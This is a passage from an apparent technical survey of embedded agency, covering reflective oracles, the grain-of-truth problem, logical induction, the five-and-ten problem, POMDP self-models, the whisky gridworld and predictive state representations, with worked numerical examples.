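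A defender of evidential conditioning can answer the two-box case by adding the missing universe, in which the imitator points blindly. If the imitator gives this universe a weight of 0.1, then after its first gesture it assigns a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 to the chosen box holding the prize. Finding the box empty would rule out the expert hypotheses, and from then on the imitator would trust its gestures no more than it should. The convergence theorem for universes guarantees such corrections whenever the true universe has positive weight. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the first choice, and an imitator that never learns what was in the box will keep trusting its gestures.

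Ortega's rule also offers an answer to the twin's dilemma. Suppose the robots have the same prior as before, and one sees the other cooperate. It now gives the hypothesis that both cooperate a weight of 0.75. It draws its next action from its hypotheses, so it cooperates with probability 0.75, without ever having treated its own move as evidence. It cooperates because it imitates. If it used the same weights to maximise its reward, it would treat the other robot's next move as independent of its own and defect.

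## Whether a model can contain the agent that uses it

Many of the guarantees for self-predicting agents require a grain of truth. That truth includes the agent's own policy, which depends on the hypotheses the agent started with. The agent also has to store and run those hypotheses with only the time and memory it has.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in it cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these policies, her best response is also in the class.

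This property fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma (3, 1, 5 and 0) and γ = 0.9. Both players have just defected, and one of them thinks her opponent is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or to go on defecting forever. If she keeps defecting, her value is 1. If she instead cooperates for two rounds, and continues only if her opponent cooperates in the second, her value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 against tit-for-tat and 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 against a permanent defector, or about 1.76 on average. She should therefore cooperate, but every policy in the class defects at this point.

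A designer could add the peacemaking policy to the class, but then the opponent might be a peacemaker too. Suppose the player assigns a probability of one half to a peacemaker and one quarter each to tit-for-tat and permanent defection. Offering peace at once is now worth about 2.38. Defecting once more, then offering peace only if the opponent hasn't, is worth about 2.44, but no policy in the enlarged class does this. Each addition changes the mixture, and the best response to the new mixture may again lie outside the class.

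AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, it is harder to compute than the environments in its mixture. A program can approximate those environments' probabilities from below, raising its estimates as it runs. But AIXI has to compare such numbers, and if a program's estimates have so far reached 0.52 for one action and 0.50 for another, it can't determine whether the second will overtake the first.

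Stronger hypotheses don't help by themselves. A designer could give them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another machine that also has one.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved the problem with a reflective oracle, a device whose answers may be random. A query consists of a number p and a program M, which may itself query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

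A program can obtain its own code by quining, query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes x equal to 1.
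- If x is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes x equal to 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. A similar program that used p = 0.7 would have to output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.3.

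Repeated queries can be used to estimate the probability that any program produces a given output. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.001. For the contrary program, the search converges on 1/2 even though the first answer is random. The program can therefore estimate the probability of its own output without determining what the output will be.

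Some programs run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may then treat the probability of 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. It divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs arbitrarily, so that every program's output probabilities sum to 1.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the world. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

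(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2,

where U₁ and U₀ are the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 0 pays $20 (a utility of 1) and action 1 pays $15 (0.75), the probability is 0.375, so the agent takes action 0. When the utilities are equal, the oracle may choose at random.

The environment may contain other agents that use the same oracle. In matching pennies, two such agents must each show heads half the time, because any other probability would give one of them a clear best reply. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents sharing an oracle play a Nash equilibrium in one-shot games, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

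A fixed-point argument proves that reflective oracles exist but gives no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues later showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it tries out partial oracles that cover the first k queries, with probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. At stage 3, for example, each of three queries has nine possible values, which gives 729 candidates. The program runs the machines in the queries for k steps, discards candidates that contradict the results, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end.

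### Putting the agent in its own class

A reflective oracle stops the regress. The class now consists of everything that programs with access to the oracle can compute. These programs can compute a mixture over the class and a best response to that mixture, with the oracle breaking ties at random. Leike and colleagues therefore obtain a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class.

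Wyeth and colleagues use the same method to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth about its own policy:

1. They take as candidates all policies that a program with the oracle can carry out.
2. They write a program for the policy mixture ζ. To update its weights, the program needs its own earlier predictions, and it gets them by querying the oracle about itself.
3. With ζ and the environment mixture ξ, an oracle program can estimate the value of each action to any precision.
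4. The oracle compares these values, and the agent takes the better action. The resulting policy is in the class, so ζ gives it positive weight.

The construction works whether or not the environments also use the oracle, but it leaves the "sensible off-policy" assumption unproved.

Wyeth and colleagues show that their class fails a condition of earlier theorems that seemed to rule out a class of this kind. John Nachbar had listed conditions that no class can meet together in games like matching pennies. The one their class fails is that for every random policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions that the random policy gives more than some minimum probability. Their class contains a policy that at step t does the opposite of what the oracle expects from the t-th program in a list. Every deterministic policy appears somewhere in that list, and at the step matching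 its position, it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. A player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal value. Adding a small random number to the payoffs almost always makes the values unequal. Players then stop randomising, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict.

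Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is too restricted to allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can produce exact ties. For example, the programs in a player's mixture might give heads 0.48 and tails 0.47, with the remaining 0.05 coming from programs that never stop. The oracle can assign 0.02 of that remainder to heads and 0.03 to tails, bringing both to 0.5. This answers the mathematical objection, but it is less convincing as a picture of real players, because the equilibrium depends on a coincidence that the oracle creates.

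A grain of truth doesn't ensure good play either. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Neither changes strategy, because each is almost certain that any change would bring a reward of 0 forever. Players that explore by Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium, even if they don't know at the start what the game is or that they have opponents.

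### The reflective universal inductor

The oracle's freedom to assign missing probability also affects what an agent predicts. Under a simplicity prior, a short program that never stops has a large weight, and the oracle can use this weight to favor either outcome. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a departure from Solomonoff's theory, in which such programs contribute nothing. (It does no lasting harm to predictions in computable worlds, where the mixture still converges to the truth.)

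The alternative from Meulemans and colleagues, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture over universes that can query the mixture through an oracle. The oracle only answers whether, given a history, the mixture assigns the next bit a probability greater than p. It is again not obvious that a consistent solution exists, because the oracle's answers depend on the mixture, which averages over programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle. They prove that one exists for every suitable prior, though it may not be unique.

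| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any program with access to the oracle | The mixture's next prediction |
| Programs that never stop | The oracle assigns their missing probability | Their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries per output | No limit | A limit that the program sets in advance |
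| Planning | Any horizon, including an infinite one | A finite horizon, with small errors |

The limit on queries matters because an exact comparison of two actions can take infinitely many queries. An agent that uses the inductor must therefore accept an error at each step, though it can reduce this error and lengthen its planning horizon over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universes containing such agents belong to the agents' own class, and that the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium.

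Both constructions require all agents to use the same oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and need to pass on the same side. One reflective oracle may have both keep left, while another may have both keep right. Robots that share an oracle will pass safely, but those with different oracles may collide even though each oracle is consistent. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "precomputed consistency" because the oracle settles in advance what the robots would otherwise have to work out together. Wyeth and colleagues also find the assumption hard to justify, except perhaps for members of one culture or parts of one mind. The assumption is more reasonable when a single agent uses an oracle to predict itself, as long as the rest of its world belongs to the class.

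### Proving oneself into the wrong choice

A consistent model of oneself can still lead to bad choices. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent has its own source code and that of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

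Given enough time to search, this agent takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. If P has a proof that the agent can find, the agent will find it and take the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
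3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of Martin Löb from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

More computing time doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent can make it only if it has enough time. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid it because their designer gives them a separate program for the results of each action, in which the chosen action replaces the agent's real output. This assumes that someone has already worked out what would happen if the agent acted differently. The grain of uncertainty in Meulemans's theory has a similar purpose, but it leaves the predictions for very unlikely actions almost unconstrained.

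### The computing-time argument

Reflective oracles show that a model can refer to the agent that uses it without contradiction, but they don't account for the computation required. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because a program can approximate it better and better as it runs. But they consider it seriously limited, because its unbounded computing power makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

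Taylor explained the difficulty for bounded agents in the discussion of *World-models containing self-models*. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for t steps needs about

t × 2ˡ

steps in total. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion. A hypothesis that contained the agent would have to predict a computation of a billion steps while taking only a thousand. Giving each hypothesis a billion steps raises the agent's own computing time to about 10¹⁵, so the ratio stays at about a million. An agent that ran only 50 hypotheses would still take 50 times as long as any one of them.

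The argument rules out step-by-step simulation, but a hypothesis may not need to simulate the agent. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes at least a billion steps, while a formula gives the sum in a few. Similarly, an agent that has taken the same route every morning for a year is easy to predict, however long it spends choosing the route.

No such shortcut works for every agent. Suppose an agent with two possible actions uses its billion steps to calculate what its mixture predicts it will do, then takes the less probable action. An agent playing matching pennies may have good reason to be this hard to predict. The mixture loses at least one bit on each action, or at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 actions. A hypothesis with an initial weight of 2⁻²⁰ can do at most 20 bits better than the mixture, so it loses at least 980 bits, while giving each action a probability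 of 1/2 would lose 1,000. Every hypothesis with at least that much initial weight is therefore nearly useless for predicting this agent.

Reflective oracles hide the problem because a weak agent can use one to look up the action probabilities of a much more powerful agent. Dewey replied that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as clever as itself. Taylor answered that each hypothesis still has far less computing time than the agent that runs it. Another participant suggested Kosoy's optimal predictors, estimates that no efficient method can improve on, but added that these are tools for analysis, not algorithms an agent could run.

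### Logical induction

A bounded agent needs sensible beliefs about computations it hasn't finished. In ordinary probability theory, a deterministic program's output has a probability of 0 or 1, even if it would take a thousand years to find out which. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed a theory of beliefs that improve through thinking as well as through observation.

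Their logical inductor gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the inductor revises its prices. Imaginary traders buy and sell shares in statements at these prices, and a share is worth 1 if its statement is true. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion by finding prices each day at which the traders, taken together, can't make a significant profit.

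Suppose an agent wants to predict a series of long computations, each of which returns a digit. If the digits follow a pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the prices come to reflect it, often long before the computations finish. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern and each digit occurs equally often, the price of "the next output is 7" approaches 0.1. The agent's own future decisions are computations too, so it can form expectations about them in the same way.

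Logical inductors can also handle statements about their own prices, such as "today's price of this statement is below 0.8". If the price were clearly below 0.8, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above, they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.8 over time, and its remaining fluctuations are too small for efficient traders to exploit. The oracle resolves the contrary program's question by randomising its answers, while the inductor relies on the limited precision of its traders.

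These guarantees hold only in the long run. They put no useful limit on how many days the prices take to become accurate, and they imply little about any single question. The known algorithm is computable, unlike a reflective oracle, but it is far too slow to use, and it doesn't show how a thousand-step hypothesis could predict a billion-step agent by a deadline. It also doesn't provide a rule for choosing actions. If the agent never takes the $10 bill, bets on what would happen if it did are never settled, so traders can't correct a mistaken price.

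### The size argument

A complete self-model would have to be as large as the agent, which seems to leave no room for anything else. This argument doesn't apply to the agent's code, which a robot can read from a memory chip. Working memory is harder to model because its contents keep changing and include the self-model.

An agent with ten bits of memory might use six of them to model its present state. The memory has 1,024 possible states and the model has 64, so on average 16 states share each version of the model. Compression helps only with memories that have a regular structure. Fewer than one in 500 possible memories have a description at least ten bits shorter than the memory itself.

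Thomas Breuer proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it if the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. The observer has the same records in any two states that differ only outside it, so it cannot tell from those records which state is real. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the world is deterministic. It also applies inside an agent if one treats the self-model as the observer and the whole agent as the system.

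Breuer's theorem rules out exact knowledge of the whole system in every possible state. It doesn't prevent an observer from measuring part of the system exactly or from knowing the laws that govern it. An agent may also be able to predict its own actions perfectly if they depend only on features its self-model records.

David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2008) defines an inference device as something with a setting, which determines a question, and a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, some setting guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" No device can infer its own answer, because neither yes nor no is a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" Two devices also can't infer each other if every combination of their settings is possible. If they could, one could be set to match the other's answer while the other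 was set to give the opposite of the first's, which is a contradiction.

This result holds regardless of the laws of physics or how much computing power the devices have. But it rules out only a guarantee of being right in every case. One device may infer another if the second can't infer the first, and two devices may predict each other correctly most of the time. Reflective oracles are consistent with the theorem because they assign a probability of 1/2 to each possible output of the contrary program and don't predict which one it will produce.

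### Smaller models of oneself

An agent can leave most of its own details out of its self-model. Suppose a delivery robot has a memory of 10,000 bits but models itself with a single bit, which records whether its battery is charged or low. While the battery is charged, the robot works, and at each step the battery runs low with probability 0.1. When the battery is low, the robot charges it, and each step of charging fills it with probability 0.5. A robot that is charged now can calculate that it will be charging two steps from now with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, without modeling the contents of its camera buffer or the code of its route planner.

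Such a model also saves time, since two multiplications can replace two full runs of the robot's program. But its accuracy depends on what the designer or the learning method has left out. If the battery actually runs low after exactly ten steps of work, the model gets the long-run average about right but can't predict when the robot will first visit the charger that day.

The robot could keep several models, perhaps one of its battery, one of its habits and one of its code. It would then need a way to decide which to use and how to correct one when another contradicts it. Demski and Garrabrant list this problem of multi-level modelling among the open questions about embedded agents.

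The convergence theorems don't apply to a small model. If every hypothesis simplifies the agent, the true universe isn't among them, so the mixture lacks the grain of truth that the theorems require. The weights may settle on a simplification that predicts well on average but fails in the situations where the agent needs it. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version of their agent, such as one based on a neural network, to lose its grain of truth in this way, and they leave open whether its performance would decline gradually or collapse.

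## Hidden-state models compared with models of the self

The delivery robot's one-bit model of its battery is an ordinary hidden-state model. The definition of a POMDP allows the hidden state to include parts of the agent itself, so a designer could also add variables for the robot's motors, camera, memory and even the parameters of its program. If this worked for every part of the robot, the robot would need no special model of itself.

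### The body as a hidden variable

Take a robot whose arm motor is either sound or worn. A sound motor carries out a command with probability 0.9 and a worn one with probability 0.5. The robot can't inspect the motor, and at first it gives "worn" a probability of 0.2. Then two commands in a row fail. This has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with a sound motor and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with a worn one, so the probability of "worn" rises to

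0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.86.

To model the motor's condition, the designer only has to replace each state with a pair of position and condition, such as "square 2, worn". Four squares and two motor conditions make eight states. If heavy loads wear out the motor, the designer includes that in the transition function T, and the robot can weigh moving a heavy load now against having a working arm later. It then protects its arm as it would protect an external object, such as a vase.

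An agent's memory can also be included in the state, so that the policy needs no memory. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes how to do this for an agent that remembers its last k observations. Each new state combines a state of the world with the k − 1 previous observations, and each new observation is a list of k original ones. In the four-square corridor, where the agent sees either "goal" or "no goal", k = 3 gives 4 × 2² = 16 states and 2³ = 8 observations.

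Some engineers already write their models this way. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a system for visual navigation, the state includes both the environment and the agent's own 3D map, memory bank and record of recent actions. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a draft research agenda, goes further. It includes memory and policy parameters in the agent's internal state, and treats the capacities of the agent's sensors, actuators and computer as variables that the agent can change.

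### Whisky and gold

A harder case for this approach is damage that affects the agent's choice of actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems, includes one where an agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but from then on it acts at random 90% of the time. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

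Suppose the coin is six moves beyond the flask, a detour around the flask takes two extra moves, and each move reduces the reward by 1. There are four possible moves, and a wrong one leaves the agent where it is. After the whisky, the agent makes the right move with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, so it needs about 18.5 moves to reach the coin. Drinking gives a total reward of 5 + 50 − 18.5 = 36.5, and the detour gives 50 − 8 = 42.

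Q-learning, a standard learning method, values each action on the assumption that the best actions will follow. It therefore values drinking at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, and it drinks. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that the agent actually took next, so it learns that drinking leads to poor results. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning ignores every such change to the agent's actions, no matter how the change depends on the policy, and so will not learn to avoid damaging itself. They also show that Sarsa ignores the whisky's effect if its updates use the action the policy selected instead of the one the agent performed. Sarsa's avoidance of the whisky is therefore not explained just by its learning about the policy it is following, as is commonly claimed.

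As with the robot that had electrodes in its computer, the result depends on which actions the history records. If it records the random moves, the whisky looks harmless. If it records the intended moves, the stumbling becomes part of T, in which a command to go right now works with probability 0.325. Q-learning then values drinking at 36.5 and takes the detour. (Designers may sometimes prefer the first kind of record. An agent that ignores changes to its actions has no incentive to hide from a supervisor who overrides them.)

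Treating damage as a state variable works if the damage changes how the agent carries out an action it has chosen. This is harder when an accident erases everything the agent has learned, because what the agent does next depends on how its learning rule restarts, and a POMDP does not include that rule.

### What stays outside the state

Even when the state includes the robot's whole body, the transition model T(s, a, s′) still takes the action as an input. It gives the result of each command but not the probability that the robot will issue it. A planner instead assumes that it will choose the best command at every later step. In *EmbodiedBrain*, the state includes the map and the memory but not the vision-language model that picks the actions. Lewandowski and colleagues' theorem about automata inside a larger world similarly assigns the automaton's internal cells to the policy and everything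 else to the POMDP.

In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), an agent consists of two functions. One chooses an action based on the memory, a = π(m), and the other updates the memory after an action and an observation, m′ = U(m, a, o). Neither function is part of the POMDP. Two agents can differ in how they would update their memories after an action they never take, but this difference does not affect their behavior in any environment.

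If the designer fixes both functions, the free input disappears. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) gives the resulting rule for the world and the memory together:

Pr(s′, m′ | s, m) = Σₐ π(a | m) · T(s, a, s′) · U(m′ | m, a, o(s′)).

Here o(s′) is the observation that state s′ produces, and both π and U may involve chance. Suppose the delivery robot decides whether to work or charge by what its memory says about the battery, and the memory is wrong one time in five. Working still runs the battery down with probability 0.1. If the battery is charged and the memory is right, the probabilities for the next step are:

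- charged battery, memory "charged": 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- charged battery, memory "low": 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- low battery, memory "low": 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- low battery, memory "charged": 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The robot will therefore go to the charger next with probability 0.26, and most of these trips will be unnecessary. An engineer could use this calculation as it stands, but the robot can't use it to choose between working and charging, because comparing them requires removing π and restoring a free action.

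The model also leaves out the belief update. A POMDP planner assumes that the agent will always update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, exactly and instantly. In the tiger problem, it calculates that the agent will be 0.97 confident of the tiger's location after two matching reports. If a faulty memory chip loses the first report, the agent will be only 0.85 confident after the second and will have to listen again. A designer can add a variable for the faulty chip, but the planner's formula for the updated belief b′ still assumes that no reports are lost.

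In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an outside observer describes the update by assigning a belief to each internal state of a machine. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state match Bayes' rule. For the tiger problem, the machine can be a counter that goes up by one when the agent hears the tiger on the left and down by one when the agent hears it on the right. The agent opens a door when the counter reaches 2 or −2. The observer interprets 1 as a confidence of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and 2 as a confidence of 0.97. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67 and moves the counter up or down by one to match, so the interpretation is consistent. The beliefs are part of the observer's description, since the counter stores no probabilities and never receives the rewards of the problem it solves.

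Csaky's set-up has the same limitation. The researcher's description of the agent includes an equation for how its memory and parameters change, but the agent's own model predicts only its next observation, given past observations and actions.

### Agents that the environment can alter

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, proposes a framework in which the environment can change an agent's sensors, actuators and learning rule. An agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain". The brain is a function that takes the reward, the percepts and the available actions, and returns an action and the brain for the next step. At each step:

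1. Every agent's sensors produce its percepts.
2. Every brain chooses an action and replaces itself with an updated brain.
3. The transition function takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. Any of them may have lost a sensor, gained an action, received a different brain or disappeared.

Nothing enters from outside, so the whole system is a Markov chain. The delivery robot and its world also formed a Markov chain once their designer had fixed the robot's program, but here the chain includes learning as well.

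Miles points out that a POMDP can imitate some of this. The designer can model a robot picking up a camera as a move to a second copy of the state space, where actions have the same effects but observations contain more detail. Miles objects that the robot has moved to an entirely different set of states although nothing about the room has changed. The objection is to the form of the model, since both versions can make the same predictions.

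The two kinds of model differ more when a sensor can read another agent's brain. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him when they arrive, and he judges this correctly 98 per cent of the time. Survival is worth 1,000,000 to her, and paying costs her 20. A hitchhiker who will pay expects 0.98 × 999,980 ≈ 979,980, and one who won't expects 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. In Miles's framework, the driver has a sensor whose input includes her brain. In a POMDP, her policy is not part of the state, so the driver cannot observe it.

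This freedom also permits definitions that make no sense. Miles gives the example of two agents whose sensors are each defined to output whatever the other's sensor outputs, which leaves both outputs undefined. Miles suggests that limits on the resources of brains and sensors would avoid such contradictions.

### Testing changes on a copy

Miles tested learning methods in a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 1 and a flask of whisky whose effect is permanent. The Q-learning agent did badly because it had no way of avoiding the whisky before drinking any, and afterwards it acted mostly at random. It did better when the grid also contained coffee that lowered the exploration rate to 0.05. The whisky had left the agent's memory intact, so it learned to drink the coffee and then avoid the whisky. It failed again when Miles added soap that erased all its learned action-values.

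Miles's own method, "just-copy-it", uses Q-learning for ordinary steps and handles changes to itself separately:

1. When the agent finds something that would modify it, it makes a copy of itself that can't make further copies.
2. The copy takes the modification while the original stands still and watches.
3. After a fixed period, 1,000 steps in Miles's pseudocode, the original deletes the copy and compares the copy's average reward with its own earlier average.
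4. If the copy did better, the original takes the modification too. Otherwise it never does.

This agent avoided the soap. It also avoided the whisky except in one run, where the copy that drank it happened to earn more, so the original drank it too. The agent accepted useful changes, such as legs that moved two squares at a time, but turned down a camera with a wider view because the extra detail made its table of action-values too large to learn within the trial.

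In another test, the agent had to sort files that a user kept changing. Some files were programs that altered any agent that ran them. One taught it a better sorting method, another took away its ability to sort, and a third erased its action-values. Just-copy-it ran only the useful one. Q-learning also ran the harmful ones and ended up earning nothing, while a version that couldn't run programs did reasonably well.

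The comparison favours just-copy-it, because Miles let it make copies and gave it sensors that detected which steps would modify it. Miles argues that Q-learning with the same abilities would have made and deleted copies at random and still drunk the whisky, but reports no test of this. The trials are also slow, since testing three items takes 3,000 steps, or 15 per cent of a 20,000-step run. A trial also can't detect harm that comes after it ends, such as the explosion of a bomb with a million-step fuse.

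Still, just-copy-it avoids some kinds of damage without modeling its own code or forecasting its own actions. It assumes that the copy is enough like itself for the copy's results to be a guide to its own. Hibbard's agent, which learns from upgrades that its designers force on it, needs a similar assumption about its past self. An agent that can't make copies, or can't survive the experiment, has to predict what a change would do.

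### States made of predictions

Miles's framework describes the agent and its world together, but it does not specify how large a model of them an agent would need. Counting the states in the designer's description does not give that size, because the count depends on the designer's choices, such as whether picking up a camera doubles the state space. A fair comparison needs a definition of "state" that depends only on what the agent can do and observe.

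Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations in 2001. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) defines a test as a sequence of future actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few "core tests", from which the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test.

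One of their examples is a row of five squares with a token on the right-hand square. The action "float" moves the token left or right at random and always shows 0. "Reset" puts it back on the right-hand square, and shows 1 if it was already there and 0 if it wasn't. The core tests ask whether a reset would show 1 now, after one float, after two, after three and after four. At the start, the predictions are

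1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375.

These five numbers are the whole state, and none of them refers to a square. After a float, each number moves one place to the left, and the agent calculates a new last number from the old list.

A system that a POMDP can describe with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests, but some systems that need only three core tests have no finite POMDP. Predictive states therefore do not need hidden variables, but the agent's choice of action remains a free input. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions, not observations.

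### Environment, agent and joint models

Baltieri and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent as well as its environment. They put two histories in the same state if both lead to the same predictions, and the states then depend on what one is trying to predict. If a′ and o′ stand for whole sequences of future actions and observations, the three kinds of model predict

environment: Pr(o′ | h, a′)

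agent: Pr(a′ | h, o′)

joint: Pr(a′, o′ | h).

In an environment model, two histories belong to the same state only if they lead to the same predictions about future observations for every possible sequence of future actions. This is a predictive state representation that uses all tests. In an agent model, a test supplies future observations, and the model predicts what the agent would do. A joint model is given neither future actions nor future observations, and predicts only what the agent and its environment will produce together.

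Each of these models is as small as its purpose allows. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves this for environment models whose state can be determined from the history. Merging all the states that give the same predictions turns any such model into the one that Baltieri and his co-authors use.

### Resetting and holding

In the example of a controller and a hidden bit, the action "reset" sets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, taken here to be 0.2.

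After a reset and a reading of 1, the agent believes that the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. Each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so if the agent holds and keeps reading 1, its belief rises to 0.94, 0.985, 0.996 and so on. If its belief is p, it predicts that the next reading after a hold will be 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The predictions for the first three beliefs are 0.68, 0.765 and 0.791. Each belief gives a different prediction, so each is a separate state. The agent could hold for any number of steps, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

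This model is usable even though it has infinitely many states. Because the environment has only two hidden states, a single number, p, identifies the model's state, and two core tests are enough to represent it. But the agent can't list the states in a finite table, and storing p exactly would take more and more memory.

The controller in the example resets and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before it resets again, and if the reading is 0, it resets at once. A model of the controller needs three states, one for each of its memory states. The joint model needs five:

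| State | Belief that the bit is 1 | Next action | Chance of reading 1 | State after a 1 | State after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irrelevant | Reset | 0.5 | B | C |
| B | 0.8 | Hold | 0.68 | D | A |
| C | 0.2 | Hold | 0.32 | E | A |
| D | 0.94 | Hold | 0.76 | A | A |
| E | 0.5 | Hold | 0.5 | A | A |

The belief may reach 0.985 after the second hold, but the controller then resets the bit, so the exact figure doesn't affect later predictions. The joint model is finite because this controller never holds more than twice in a row.

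The joint model is not the largest, even though it covers both the agent and the environment. Baltieri and colleagues show that the number of joint states is at most the number of environment states times the number of agent states, but only if knowing both states is enough to predict what the pair will do next. Here the product is infinite, so it gives no useful limit.

### Leaving out the actions that never happen

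A model of the environment can also be small if it covers only actions that the agent might take. In the example, this restricted model has six states, five of which correspond to the states of the joint model. The sixth is a sink, which the model enters when someone asks about an action that the controller would never take at that point. From then on, the model outputs only a symbol for "no answer".

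Baltieri and his co-authors prove that a joint model always determines the restricted environment model. If the agent might take action a after history h, then

Pr(o | h, a) = Pr(a, o | h) / Pr(a | h),

and the joint model supplies both numbers on the right. For example, if an agent will hold and read 1 with probability 0.34, and hold and read 0 with probability 0.16, then a reading after a hold is 1 with probability 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. Two histories that agree on all joint predictions must also agree on these ratios, now and at every later step. They therefore belong to the same state of the restricted model, which can have at most one more state than the joint model, namely the sink. It can also have fewer, because joint states that differ only in how often the agent takes each action may merge.

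If the agent would never take action a, the formula divides zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues introduced a small amount of uncertainty to address this problem. The sink is less misleading than an arbitrary prediction, but it doesn't help an agent improve.

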